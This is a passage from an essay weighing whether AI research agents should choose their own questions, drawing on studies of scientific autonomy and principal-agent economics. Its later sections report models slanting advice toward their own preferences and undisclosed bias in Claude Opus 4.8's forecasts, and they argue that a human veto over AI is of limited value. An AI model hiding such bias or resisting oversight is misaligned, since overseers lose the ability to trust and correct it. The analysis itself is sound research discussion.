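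The study's design probably exaggerates the difference. The models were prompted to look for gaps across a set of papers, which encourages ideas that connect the papers. The study also compares one model with thousands of scientists, any one of whom might have a narrow range too. But a laboratory can't use 11,000 different models, and if many laboratories let the same few choose their questions, the tendencies of those models could narrow a whole field.

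Using models from several developers may not solve this. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found that 12 models from four providers tended to generate similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. They attribute this partly to the last stage of training, which rewards answers that human raters prefer and so favours the consensus. They worry that a model asked for a better solid battery electrolyte would keep proposing materials from familiar families. Published papers also rarely record failed experiments, so a model can't learn from them which approaches other laboratories have abandoned.

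Bisht and colleagues argue that AI can narrow science even when people choose the questions, because people turn to problems with plenty of data and an easy measure of success. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption reduced the range of topics by 4.6%. This suggests that having people choose the questions is not enough to preserve variety, and that it may also matter which questions their tools make easy to answer.

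### Tests of research taste

Several groups tried to measure research taste directly in 2026, and each had to define it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, which it measures by citations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a small model to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. Both measures are easy to apply, but citations partly reflect fashion, and a high benchmark score shows good taste only if someone has already chosen a worthwhile problem. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes forecasting what will succeed from choosing what a particular project should do next, and tests the latter.

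Another approach is to test whether a model can predict what researchers will do. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the literature on a topic up to a certain date and compared up to five of their ideas with later papers. Qwen2.5, a family of small models, scored higher than GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, and a broad forecast can match more papers. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of its advantage came from this breadth.

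Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with six current models in *IdeaTaste*. The models read literature with a 2025 cutoff and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with papers from 2026. As a group, the proposals drew on as wide a range of literature as the papers did and took up many of the same tasks and methods, but they rarely contained the same concrete approaches.

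A test like this could penalise originality, since a good question that no human had thought of would match no paper. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing their source. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests most were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

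This is the best recent evidence that machines still choose worse than people, but it has two limits. The experts judged how well they expected the ideas to succeed, and Si's study shows how unreliable such expectations can be. The human ideas had also survived months of work before publication, while the machines' proposals were untested. The results suggest that the models' main weakness is turning a topic into a concrete approach that researchers would go on to pursue. They were better at finding topics a research community cares about.

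Wolf's essay proposed a similar test, in which a model that doesn't know about a recent discovery would have to ask the questions that lead to it. *IdeaTaste* applies the idea to ordinary papers. A test on discoveries as rare as relativity or gene editing would have very few cases.

### Correct, new and important

The evidence about systems that choose their own questions or directions is strongest on whether their results are correct and weakest on whether those results are important.

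| System | Correct | New | Important |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDiscovery | Annotators judged 98% of sampled experiments on one dataset correctly implemented | People's surprise, which is only indirect evidence | People's ratings of interest and usefulness |
| Kosmos | Experts checked 102 statements | Collaborators rated its valuable findings as moderately to completely new | Collaborators estimated how many findings were valuable |
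| Purdue swarms | Lean proofs for some results, and a partial human check | The agents' own literature searches | The researchers' impression |

The three properties do not always occur together in practice. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 project in which AI attempted 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 candidate solutions graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, so counting correct answers would have overstated the project's productivity several times over. Most of the solutions were rediscoveries.

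Peer review combines all three properties in one decision, and reviewers often disagree. Lu and colleagues compared their automated reviewer's decisions with those of conference reviewers, using a measure on which guessing scores about 50%. The automated reviewer scored 66% on recent papers, the same as human reviewers scored when a conference had two groups judge the same submissions. An automated reviewer can therefore match human judgement of a paper without being a reliable guide to the paper's importance.

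Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest judging importance by later outcomes, such as whether other researchers use or replicate a result. Most of these systems are too new to be judged this way. A fair test would also compare them with people, who choose plenty of unimportant questions too. Researchers could give one system a mix of its own questions and questions from experts, with the same budget for each, and see after a few years which answers other people had built on. Si and colleagues came closest to this, but they compared ideas within assigned topics and followed them only as far as reviews of short papers.

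## Do human researchers do better when they choose their own topics?

Scientists have long had different amounts of freedom in their work, and economists and management researchers have used these differences to test whether more choice leads to better work. Some of the scientists' results are old enough to judge by what other people built on them. The studies rarely cover every choice a researcher could make. For example, a biologist may pick a question but then have to stay with it for five years, while an engineer may have full control over the method but no say over the question.

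### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, mostly funds specific projects that scientists propose. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, chooses scientists based on their record and a broad outline of their plans, and lets them change course later. The study compares 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers.

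Nobody had assigned these scientists to a funder at random, so Azoulay and colleagues made two adjustments. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Howard Hughes appointees. They also compared changes over time instead of final totals:

effect = (investigators after − investigators before) − (prize winners after − prize winners before).

Suppose the investigators went from four papers a year to seven, and the prize winners from four to five. The investigators would probably have gained one paper a year without the appointment, as the prize winners did, so the estimated effect of the appointment is two papers a year.

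| Outcome | Howard Hughes investigators compared with prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 96% more |
| Papers with fewer citations than the scientist's own least-cited earlier paper | 35% more |

Azoulay and colleagues take the third figure as a sign that the investigators took more risks. But the investigators also published 39% more papers, and a scientist who publishes more will have more failures even without taking more risks. The increase in top papers is harder to explain this way, because it is much larger than the increase in output.

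The investigators' papers also used newer keywords and drew citations from a wider range of journals, which suggests that the investigators moved into new topics. But the keywords were newer by an average of only about 0.027 years, or ten days, according to a critical review on the science blog Nintil.

Both groups proposed their own research, so the study does not compare chosen topics with assigned ones. The investigators had more freedom to drop a question or direction once funded, and they had more time. More than 80% of Howard Hughes renewals succeed, and the median investigator keeps the funding for 16 years. Those who lose it get two more years of support while they look for other funding. The institute pays around $1 million a year and requires its investigators to spend 75% of their time on research. Any of these advantages could improve a scientist's work even if the scientist never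 changed topic.

### How much of the effect is selection?

The institute also looked for people who were already exceptional. Before their appointments, the investigators had on average published 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners. By the end of their careers, the unadjusted ratio was 2.65. Nintil doubts that statistical adjustment can make such different groups comparable. The institute interviews its candidates, and a panel may notice qualities that don't appear in a publication record. The model Azoulay and colleagues used to predict who would be appointed explained only 16% of the variation.

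They accept that the panel might have recognised scientists who were about to branch out anyway. They reply that the two groups' earlier papers were about equally novel and drew citations from an equally wide range of journals, so the investigators had shown no unusual tendency to explore beforehand.

Luck could also have distorted the comparison. Some of the prize winners may have had a few lucky years and then returned to their usual level. Their rate of top papers did fall later, which makes the investigators look better by comparison.

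The size of the effect also depends on the method. The 96% comes from an estimate that is more sensitive to trends that began before the appointments. A simpler estimate gives 43%. Even 43% would be a large benefit, but the study can't show how much of it came from freedom and how much from money, time or the choice of people.

### The Pioneer awards

NIH has a similar programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which pays about $700,000 a year for five years. An evaluation that Nintil reviews compared the 35 scientists who won it between 2004 and 2006 with finalists who missed out, Howard Hughes investigators, and holders of ordinary NIH grants, some matched to the winners and some drawn at random. The evaluators counted citations and had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

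The award winners and the Howard Hughes investigators did about equally well overall. The finalists came next, followed by the matched grant holders and then the random ones. The finalists are the most useful comparison because they wanted the same freedom and nearly won it. But they had slightly weaker citation records to begin with, so selection could also explain this difference.

For the same money, however, NIH could have funded a set of ordinary grants that produced about twice as many papers, and most such sets would have earned more citations in total. But about half of the award winners' papers were in the top 1% of journals, compared with 30% for the matched grant holders. Whether the award is a good use of money therefore depends on how much more a very important paper is worth than several ordinary ones.

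In interviews for an earlier evaluation, seven of 21 winners said they had ended up working on something other than what they had planned, and six thought their project had failed. About 80% of unsuccessful applicants still pursued at least part of their idea, with other grants or no funding, and 24% pursued all of it. Holders of ordinary grants also have more freedom than their grant terms suggest, because they have often done part of the work before they apply and they spend some of the money on other things. The difference between free and restricted scientists is therefore smaller than it appears, so these studies may understate what freedom is worth.

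### A randomised test with students

One large experiment removed the problem of selection by using random assignment. In *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (2023), Boss, Dahlander and colleagues studied 939 students in 310 teams at a German university. The students, mostly future engineers, were taking a compulsory business course in which each team spent 11 weeks developing a proposal for a new company. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group could choose their business idea, another their teammates, the third both and the fourth neither. Teams that couldn't choose an idea got one at random from a list of 15. The students didn't know they were in an experiment.

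Forty entrepreneurs and investors judged the finished proposals without seeing the students' names. Three of them scored each proposal on six measures, including novelty, feasibility and how much of an imaginary $1 million they would invest. Boss and colleagues put the measures on a common scale,

z = (team's score − mean score of no-choice teams) / (standard deviation of no-choice teams),

and averaged them. The second column of the table adjusts for differences between the judges, the course mentors and the three semesters.

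| What the team chose | Adjusted effect | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|
| Idea only | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Teammates only | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.10 |

An effect of 0.40 would lift an average team above about 66% of the teams that had no choice, if the scores follow a normal distribution. The estimated investment rose from about $14,000 to $31,000. Boss and colleagues adjusted the results because mentors were not evenly spread across the four groups. The raw differences are smaller, particularly for teams that chose only their teammates, so the exact sizes depend on the adjustment.

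Teams with both kinds of choice gained almost nothing, though they would have gained 0.60 if the two separate effects had added up. These teams rated their own chance of success nearly 14 percentage points higher than the no-choice teams rated theirs, although the judges saw no significant difference. Boss and colleagues suggest that students who worked with friends on their own idea became overconfident and stopped trying hard enough. They proposed this after other explanations, such as a lack of variety within teams, failed to account for the result. They allowed for how confident the students had been before the course, but measured the teams' confidence in their own projects only at the end. The study therefore can't show that overconfidence came first and made the teams work less hard.

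The students who chose their ideas don't seem to have picked better ones. Boss and colleagues had 20 online workers rate short descriptions of 15 chosen ideas and the 15 assigned ones, and the ratings did not differ significantly. If that is right, the benefit came from how the teams developed their ideas after choosing them. But online workers are not investors, and Si and colleagues found that even experts are poor at predicting which research ideas will turn out well.

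### Choice against a random draw

Assigning ideas at random is a weak comparison, because a good supervisor would try to give each team a problem that suited it and might achieve some of the benefit of letting teams choose. Boss and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that managers often know little about who is suited to a new kind of task. Their data also suggest that better matching would have helped only a little. Teams that chose their idea reported a better fit with their interests and skills, but this accounted for only about 13% of the improvement. The rest may have come from motivation, or from aspects of fit that the survey missed.

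The assigned ideas came with a sketch of one possible solution, so choosing an idea meant choosing the question and, to some extent, the direction. People had set the scope and objective for every team, since all of them had to propose a business that could make money and faced the same judges.

Writing an 11-week business proposal is also very different from doing open-ended research. The benefit of choosing an idea was detectable between the 26th and 89th percentiles of performance, but not among the best proposals. In science, a few exceptional results can matter more than the average, and the Howard Hughes study found its largest effect among exceptional results. Both studies found that more choice tends to help, but they differ on where in the range of performance it helps.

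### Inventors in companies

Companies have their own reasons for giving some researchers more freedom than others. Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico (2020), in *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development*, found that researchers had the most freedom on projects with either a lot of relevant equipment and other resources or very little. They suggest that companies give researchers freedom on well-equipped projects to get better decisions, and on poorly equipped ones to keep them motivated.

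It is hard to learn from a simple comparison of free and closely managed researchers. If a company grants freedom on a project that is already struggling, for example, the project may fail for reasons unrelated to who made the decisions.

Khashabi (2015) examined the results of such freedom in *Essays on Economics of Innovation*, a doctoral thesis whose relevant chapters Gambardella and Panico co-wrote. The thesis uses a survey of inventors with European patents, covering 20 European countries, the United States, Japan and Israel. The inventors rated, from 1 to 6, their freedom to select their tasks or projects, to divide their time between them, and to set their working hours. The three ratings add up to a single score, but only the first concerns choosing a question. An inventor with no say over projects could still score 13 out of 18 by giving the other two the highest rating.

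Inventors with more freedom produced patents of higher scientific value on both measures the thesis used. The first was the number of scientific publications that patent examiners listed as relevant, available for 404 cases. The second was the inventor's own rating of how far the invention went beyond existing technology, available for 2,120 cases. The second measure is weaker because inventors who enjoy their freedom may rate their inventions generously.

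Freedom did not increase commercial value, which Khashabi measured by whether the company had used the invention or planned to. The effect was insignificant and sometimes negative, especially when the inventor's experience did not fit the project well. Khashabi attributes this to a conflict between what researchers and companies want, and gives the example of Wallace Carothers, who invented nylon at DuPont. Carothers wanted to keep studying the material's basic properties, while DuPont wanted a fibre it could sell.

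A researcher who follows a scientific interest may do better science but be less useful to their employer, so whether freedom works depends on who is judging. The survey can't establish that freedom caused either result, because companies decide which researchers get that freedom.

Even researchers with assigned projects often work on their own ideas. *When Do R&D Employees Engage in Bottom-Up Inventions?* describes inventions that employees start voluntarily, outside any formal project. It proposes that the least and most productive employees are the most likely to do this. If so, comparing chosen and assigned inventions within a company partly means comparing different kinds of employees.

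### Where direction from above did well

Research on creativity has generally found that teams do better when they can decide how to solve a problem. Much less research has examined whether they should also decide which problem to solve. Yang, Criscuolo and Sharapov (2025) distinguished between these two decisions in *Autonomous inventions, problem formulation, and inventive outcomes*. They studied reports that research staff at one company wrote about their inventions, each describing the problem the invention was meant to solve. Some teams had found the problem themselves, while others had received it from a manager.

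Teams that found their own problems described them more simply, and inventions that started from simpler descriptions tended to be less creative. In the battery example, a chemist might note only that the cells fail in the cold. A manager's brief might also require a solution that is cheap, doesn't raise the risk of fire and works with the existing electrodes. A team that starts with all these constraints may have to search more widely for an answer.

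This is direct evidence about the choice of question, and it favours having managers choose. But it comes from one company, and managers may have picked problems that were more complex to begin with. The relationship also varied with team members' expertise and how many other projects they had. Yang and colleagues identify one way that choosing a problem can reduce creativity, but choosing may also help in other ways.

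Funders can also steer scientists towards topics without ordering anyone to work on them. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied NIH grants that were open only to research on topics the agency had named, though scientists could choose whether to apply. He estimated that it took a lot of extra money to get scientists to change their topic even slightly. But the grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the cost. A funder can therefore set the question and still get good research if it pays enough and lets scientists volunteer.

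Managers can also intervene after a project has started. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020) describes this practice at ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research. Its programme directors can change a project's milestones, budget and timetable, or end it early, which lets them influence the direction and subgoals of work that the researchers proposed. Because the agency normally manages its projects actively, we can't tell from them how the same teams would have done if left alone.

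In a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which Nintil discusses, the best way to get breakthroughs is to fund many projects and end those that don't soon show promise. The model assumes that the projects already exist, but scientists propose what they expect a funder to support. Someone who fears losing the money after two years is unlikely to propose an idea that needs ten, so the most ambitious projects might never reach the funder. Lehman and Stanley's objection to fixed scores also applies, since a project that looks unpromising after two years may be a stepping stone to a later breakthrough.

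### What the researchers were free to choose

The studies differ in which level of goal they left to the researchers, and in who made the choice for everyone else.

| Study | What the freer researchers could choose | Who chose for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Whether to change question or direction after receiving the money | The scientists themselves, in advance |
| Boss and colleagues | Question and part of the direction | A random draw |
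| Khashabi | A mixture of projects, tasks and working time | The company, to varying degrees |
| Yang and colleagues | Question | Managers |

None of these studies let people choose their scope freely. The Howard Hughes investigators stayed in biomedical science, and the students had to propose a business. The studies therefore don't show whether a researcher who could work in any field would pick a good one.

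Only Yang and colleagues compared questions researchers chose themselves with questions chosen by someone who knew the field, and theirs is the only study in the table in which choosing the question was associated with worse results. It covered one company, which is too little to settle the matter. Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li wrote in 2020 (quoted by Nintil) that they knew of no empirical evidence on whether science does better when investigators propose the work or when a hierarchy decides what to fund. NIH would be a good place to test this, because it spends about 10% of its budget on its own laboratories, whose scientists have secure salaries and don't apply for grants. But pay rules make it hard for those laboratories to hire and keep the best people, so a comparison with grant-funded scientists would have to separate the effect of freedom from differences between the researchers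 themselves.

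## Which reasons for human autonomy apply to machines?

The Howard Hughes study and the student experiment both found benefits from giving people more choice, but neither established why. People may work harder on what they chose, or know more about the work than their managers do. Freedom may also protect them when early attempts fail, or help them find problems that suit them. A machine would gain from choosing its own goals only if the reason people benefit also applies to machines.

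### Motivation

The psychologist Teresa Amabile argues that people are most creative when they are intrinsically motivated, meaning they enjoy the work itself. Sawyer, in *When Rewards Kill Creativity*, adds that considering how others will judge the work can narrow a person's thinking while they do it.

People also give up money for freedom. Scott Stern (2004) compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that companies that let scientists publish offered lower pay. Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen (2010) studied more than 1,700 scientists and engineers in companies. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge and independence produced more innovations, as did those who cared more about money. Longer hours did not explain most of the difference.

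None of this requires people to choose their own question. The Management And Accounting Web summarises Amabile's advice to managers as giving people freedom over the means but not the ends. Even this freedom can make people less creative if they have no relevant experience, as *Is task autonomy beneficial for creativity?* found in an experiment with 148 people.

*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) tested the choice of goals more directly. Some participants wrote three goals for themselves, while others received goals written by a language model. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who wrote their own goals said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those who received the model's. Participants who wrote their own goals also remembered them better, although the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines. People in a laboratory may therefore put less effort into their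 experiments if a machine chooses the questions.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in language models. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, they asked five older models to rate their motivation for some 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by another model, at 0.33 to 0.41. But the tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion, so the models may just have given low ratings to tasks they would do badly. Telling a model that a task was futile or meaningless reduced its effort and performance, while encouragement and rewards had mixed effects.

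Rewarding a model with an outcome it prefers does not seem to improve its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes if its essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Asking may be enough to get a language model's full effort, although a manager can't get a person's full effort that way.

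Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found similarly weak effects on performance. On a reading test, the largest difference in a model's accuracy between working for a charity it favoured and one it disfavoured was less than one percentage point. They found no difference on harder tasks that required tools, but ran too few trials to rule out a small one.

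These experiments varied the reward for a task. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing choice itself in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to send a small amount of bitcoin with a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most when they could choose the recipient. They tried fewer times when people assigned the recipient, even one the models tended to choose. GPT-5.5 didn't show this pattern, and free choice ranked ninth of its 15 conditions.

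This is the best evidence that choice can affect a machine's persistence, but it comes from an exploratory test with 50 runs per condition, and repeating a failed payment is not research. Persistence can also be a fault. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* describes a game in which players chose which animal to collect and could switch to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its first choice in 30 of 40 runs, whatever the conditions. GPT-5 was slower than people to abandon goals, so it completed fewer of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model does better research on a question it chose than on the same question assigned by a person.

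### Knowledge

The argument from knowledge goes back to a dispute over whether governments should plan science. In 1935, the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin told the chemist Michael Polanyi that science ultimately exists to serve practical and economic needs (Hartl, 2012, *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*). On this view, the state should direct research as it directs the production of goods.

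The British physicist J. D. Bernal made a fuller case for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought science was poorly funded and badly coordinated, and that it served profit and war when it could have served human welfare. He wanted scientists to help draw up the plans, and the plans to be flexible enough to allow for unexpected discoveries.

Polanyi (1962) replied in *The Republic of Science* with the example of a group assembling a jigsaw puzzle. Each helper watches one part of the puzzle and adds a piece when one fits. Everyone can see what the others have done, and each new piece creates chances for someone else. If one person directed all the helpers, the group could spot opportunities only as fast as that person could.

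In Polanyi's puzzle analogy, the pieces stand for research problems, so his argument covers the choice of question as well as direction. But the helpers already agree on which puzzle to assemble, and Bernal was largely concerned with how that puzzle is chosen. A government could fund more research on disease and still let scientists choose which problems to work on within it.

Machines doing research also have knowledge that the people in charge of them lack. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that an agent's results, reasoning and working text can contain information that is hard for anyone else to observe. An agent that has tried 50 constructions for a proof has a better basis for choosing the next one than a person who has read a one-page summary.

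However, software can copy an agent's whole written record to another machine, whereas a chemist can't hand over 20 years of experience. So a central machine could follow much more of the puzzle than Polanyi's director could, as OpenAI's coding agent did during the Navier–Stokes work. This weakens the case for letting every agent choose its own direction, but not the case for letting machines rather than people choose directions, because a person still couldn't read all the records.

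Knowledge of the work is also not enough to choose a question. An agent may know which electrolyte experiment is likely to succeed without knowing, as the battery group does, that the group's customers care more about fire risk than charging in the cold.

### Tolerance of failure

A new approach often does worse than a familiar one at first. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how an employer should pay someone to try the new one anyway.

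In a simplified example, a chemist has two rounds of work and is paid for each success. A familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 35% chance of always working, and otherwise it never works. If the new method fails in the first round, the chemist can return to the familiar one, provided the employer allows a second round.

| Plan | Expected successes if work continues after a failure | Expected successes if one failure ends the work |
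|---|---|---|
| Familiar method in both rounds | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.000 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.750 |
| New method first | 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.700 |

Trying the new method is better if the chemist can survive a failure and worse otherwise. Manso concludes that the best pay scheme tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. It also needs job security, along with prompt feedback so that people learn when to change their approach.

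Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental* tested this with people who had to choose between exploring new strategies and improving a familiar one. A scheme that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success led to more innovation and better performance than fixed wages or ordinary performance pay. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 60% of people on fixed wages ended with the best business location, compared with 40% on performance pay.

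A machine has no job to lose, but the people who run it can still penalize early failure. An evolutionary search that discards every low scorer can drop a new approach before it has had time to improve. The archives in MAP-Elites and the Darwin Gödel Machine reduce this risk by keeping some designs that score below the best, much as job security protects a researcher whose early results are poor. Training that rewards only quick successes could also teach a model to stay with familiar methods.

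The wording of instructions may also matter. *Trust Over Fear* (2026) suggests that when an AI agent looks for software bugs, expressing trust encourages deep exploration, while fear encourages the agent to cover the basics.

Machines therefore need to be allowed to fail, but people can tolerate their failures and still choose the goal. People can assign a question, allow 100 failed attempts and keep the unusual results. OpenAI accepted many failed attempts to get its October results. Failure is also easier to tolerate when an attempt costs a few hundred dollars than when it takes five years of a scientist's career.

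### Matching

People differ in skills and interests, and they often know things about themselves that a manager doesn't. Letting them choose their work can match them to tasks that suit them, though better fit explained only a small part of the benefit in the student experiment.

Identical copies of a model start out equally good at any given problem, so it makes no difference which copy takes which problem. Copies can become different as they read different papers and run different experiments, but the benefit of matching them to problems then comes from what they have learned.

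Copies may also make similar choices. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that were given no task. The agents produced projects in all six runs with GPT-5 and o3, and turned to philosophy in all three with Claude Opus. These are very few runs, but the results are consistent with the convergence of Anthropic's undirected research agents. If 1,000 copies choose freely, they may pick the same few problems, whereas 1,000 scientists would choose a wider range.

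Different models could gain more from matching, since one may be better at algebra and another at laboratory planning. But their preferences would not sort them very well, because models tend to prefer similar tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The median rank correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79 for types of question. It was about 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks from different industries, which leaves more room for sorting.

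Choosing a task also doesn't show that a model is good at it. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks such as alphabetical sorting, and that more capable models had a stronger tendency to do so. A laboratory that let such models choose their work might get too few replications and routine measurements. It could learn more about their abilities by testing them on sample problems, then assign work based on the results.

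### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied when the person in charge should let a better-informed agent decide. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies their theory to AI, explains that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An overloaded manager may keep the right to choose every project but approve whatever the staff propose.

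Giving employees real authority encourages them to look for good projects, because they expect less interference, but the manager loses some control. For machines, the benefit is doubtful, since an instruction to search hard may work just as well, but the manager still loses some control.

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) applies similar reasoning to universities and companies. Scientists value control over their work, so a company has to pay them more to follow directions. In return, the company can have them work only on the most valuable line of research.

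Suppose a free scientist costs $100,000 a year and spends 80% of their time on the line of research a sponsor cares about, while a directed scientist costs $150,000 a year and spends all of their time on it. The table shows the expected value to the sponsor at two stages of research, before and after subtracting pay.

| Stage | Free scientist | Directed scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Early, when a full year's work is worth $140,000 | $112,000 − $100,000 = $12,000 | $140,000 − $150,000 = −$10,000 |
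| Late, when a full year's work is worth $1 million | $800,000 − $100,000 = $700,000 | $1,000,000 − $150,000 = $850,000 |

Early research is worth less because many steps must still succeed before anyone can sell a product, so the saving on researchers' pay matters more than the lost attention. This is why Aghion and colleagues think academic freedom can be indispensable at that stage.

A language model costs the same whether or not it chooses its own work. If directed research also cost $100,000, it would be worth $40,000 at the early stage, and freedom would have no advantage at either stage. But the calculation assigns no value to the sponsor from the scientist's other 20% of time. Lehman and Stanley would object that those detours may be stepping stones to later research.

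### A simple test for delegation

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, leaves out pay and compares the agent's knowledge with how far its aims differ from the principal's, so his model fits machines better.

Suppose the battery group must divide next year's experiments between solvents and salts. Let θ be the best share for solvents, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Only the group's AI agent knows θ, but it always chooses θ + b, where b is its bias. If the best share is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the agent chooses 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between the chosen share and the best one.

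- **The group decides alone.** Its best guess is 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- **The agent decides.** The loss is always b².

Delegation is better if b² < 1/12, which means b is below about 0.29. An agent can therefore be noticeably biased and still choose better than people who know nothing about the answer.

### How reports change the comparison

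The group could also ask the agent to report θ and make the decision itself. If the report were honest and exact, the group would choose θ, lose nothing and have no reason to delegate.

But a biased agent may distort its report. If the group accepted any number it gave, an agent with b = 0.1 would report 0.5 when θ was 0.4. A group that knows this will stop trusting exact figures and believe only vague reports. With b = 0.1, the agent can credibly tell the group only whether θ is above or below 0.3. When θ is exactly 0.3, the agent would like a share of 0.4. This is midway between 0.15 and 0.65, the shares the group would choose after the two reports, so the agent gains nothing by lying.

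Economists use the term "cheap talk" for reports that nobody can check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks cheap talk as less trustworthy than verifiable disclosure, in which people can check the evidence. The table compares the expected losses. The checked report places θ within a range of width 0.2.

| Bias b | Group alone | Group, after the best cheap talk | Group, after a checked report | Agent decides |
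|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0833 | 0.0065 | 0.0033 | 0.0004 |
| 0.10 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0033 | 0.0400 |
| 0.35 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0033 | 0.1225 |

Cheap talk can beat delegation here only when the bias is so large that the talk carries no information. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* attributes this general conclusion to Dessein, but shows that cheap talk can sometimes beat delegation in other cases if an intermediary with the opposite bias filters the reports.

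Checking changes the result much more. If a checked report narrows θ to a range of width w, the remaining variance is w²/12, and delegation is better only if b is below about 0.29 × w. With w = 0.2, the limit falls from 0.29 to 0.058. Better reporting therefore gives people more reason to keep the decision.

People can check a machine in ways they can't check an employee. They can save its reasoning, rerun it from the same starting point, or question separate copies that can't coordinate their answers. But models may slant what they report. Slama and colleagues found that models' charity advice closely followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even though those preferences barely affected performance. Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 estimated a lower chance of the AI bubble popping when someone was considering an investment in Anthropic than when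 someone was considering one in OpenAI. It usually didn't disclose this influence, so reading a model's stated reasoning may not reveal a bias.

### What the simple case leaves out

The example assumes that the group knows the bias b. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) object that this is unrealistic for AI. When the bias is uncertain, the expected loss from delegating is the average of b², which can be much larger than the square of the average bias.

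Suppose there is an 85% chance that b is 0.05 and a 15% chance that it is 0.8. The average bias is about 0.16, well below the limit of 0.29. But the expected loss is 0.85 × 0.0025 + 0.15 × 0.64, or about 0.098, which is more than the group loses when it decides alone. Letting the agent decide can therefore be worse on average even if the agent is probably well aligned.

The source of an AI's bias is also unclear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, and that it goes wrong because people can't write down everything they want or see all the information it uses. The experiments on preferences suggest that training can also give an AI consistent leanings that nobody intended. Bias from either source would count towards b.

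The agent may not know θ either. If its estimate has an error that is independent of θ, with mean zero and variance v, the expected loss from delegation is b² + v. When the agent is choosing a research question, v could be large, since even experts predict poorly which research ideas will succeed.

Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent may have options people lack, so it faces different decisions than they would. They prove, under certain assumptions, that delegating every kind of decision to an agent makes sense only if its values agree almost perfectly with those of the person delegating. Delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement, if the agent's knowledge or extra options are valuable enough.

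A principal can also share control with an agent. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that letting an agent make some decisions can improve its reports about the rest when the activities are complements, but makes those reports worse when the activities are substitutes. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless its conflict with the agent is extreme. This is a weak argument against a human veto over AI, because a veto is mainly useful against the rare agent with extreme bias.

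People can estimate b more easily for some goals than for others. An agent that chooses which solvent to measure next makes hundreds of choices, and the battery group can compare them with the later experimental results. An agent that chooses the group's research question might do so once a year, and the group may need a decade to learn whether it chose well.

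## What human choice of goals costs, and what developers are doing

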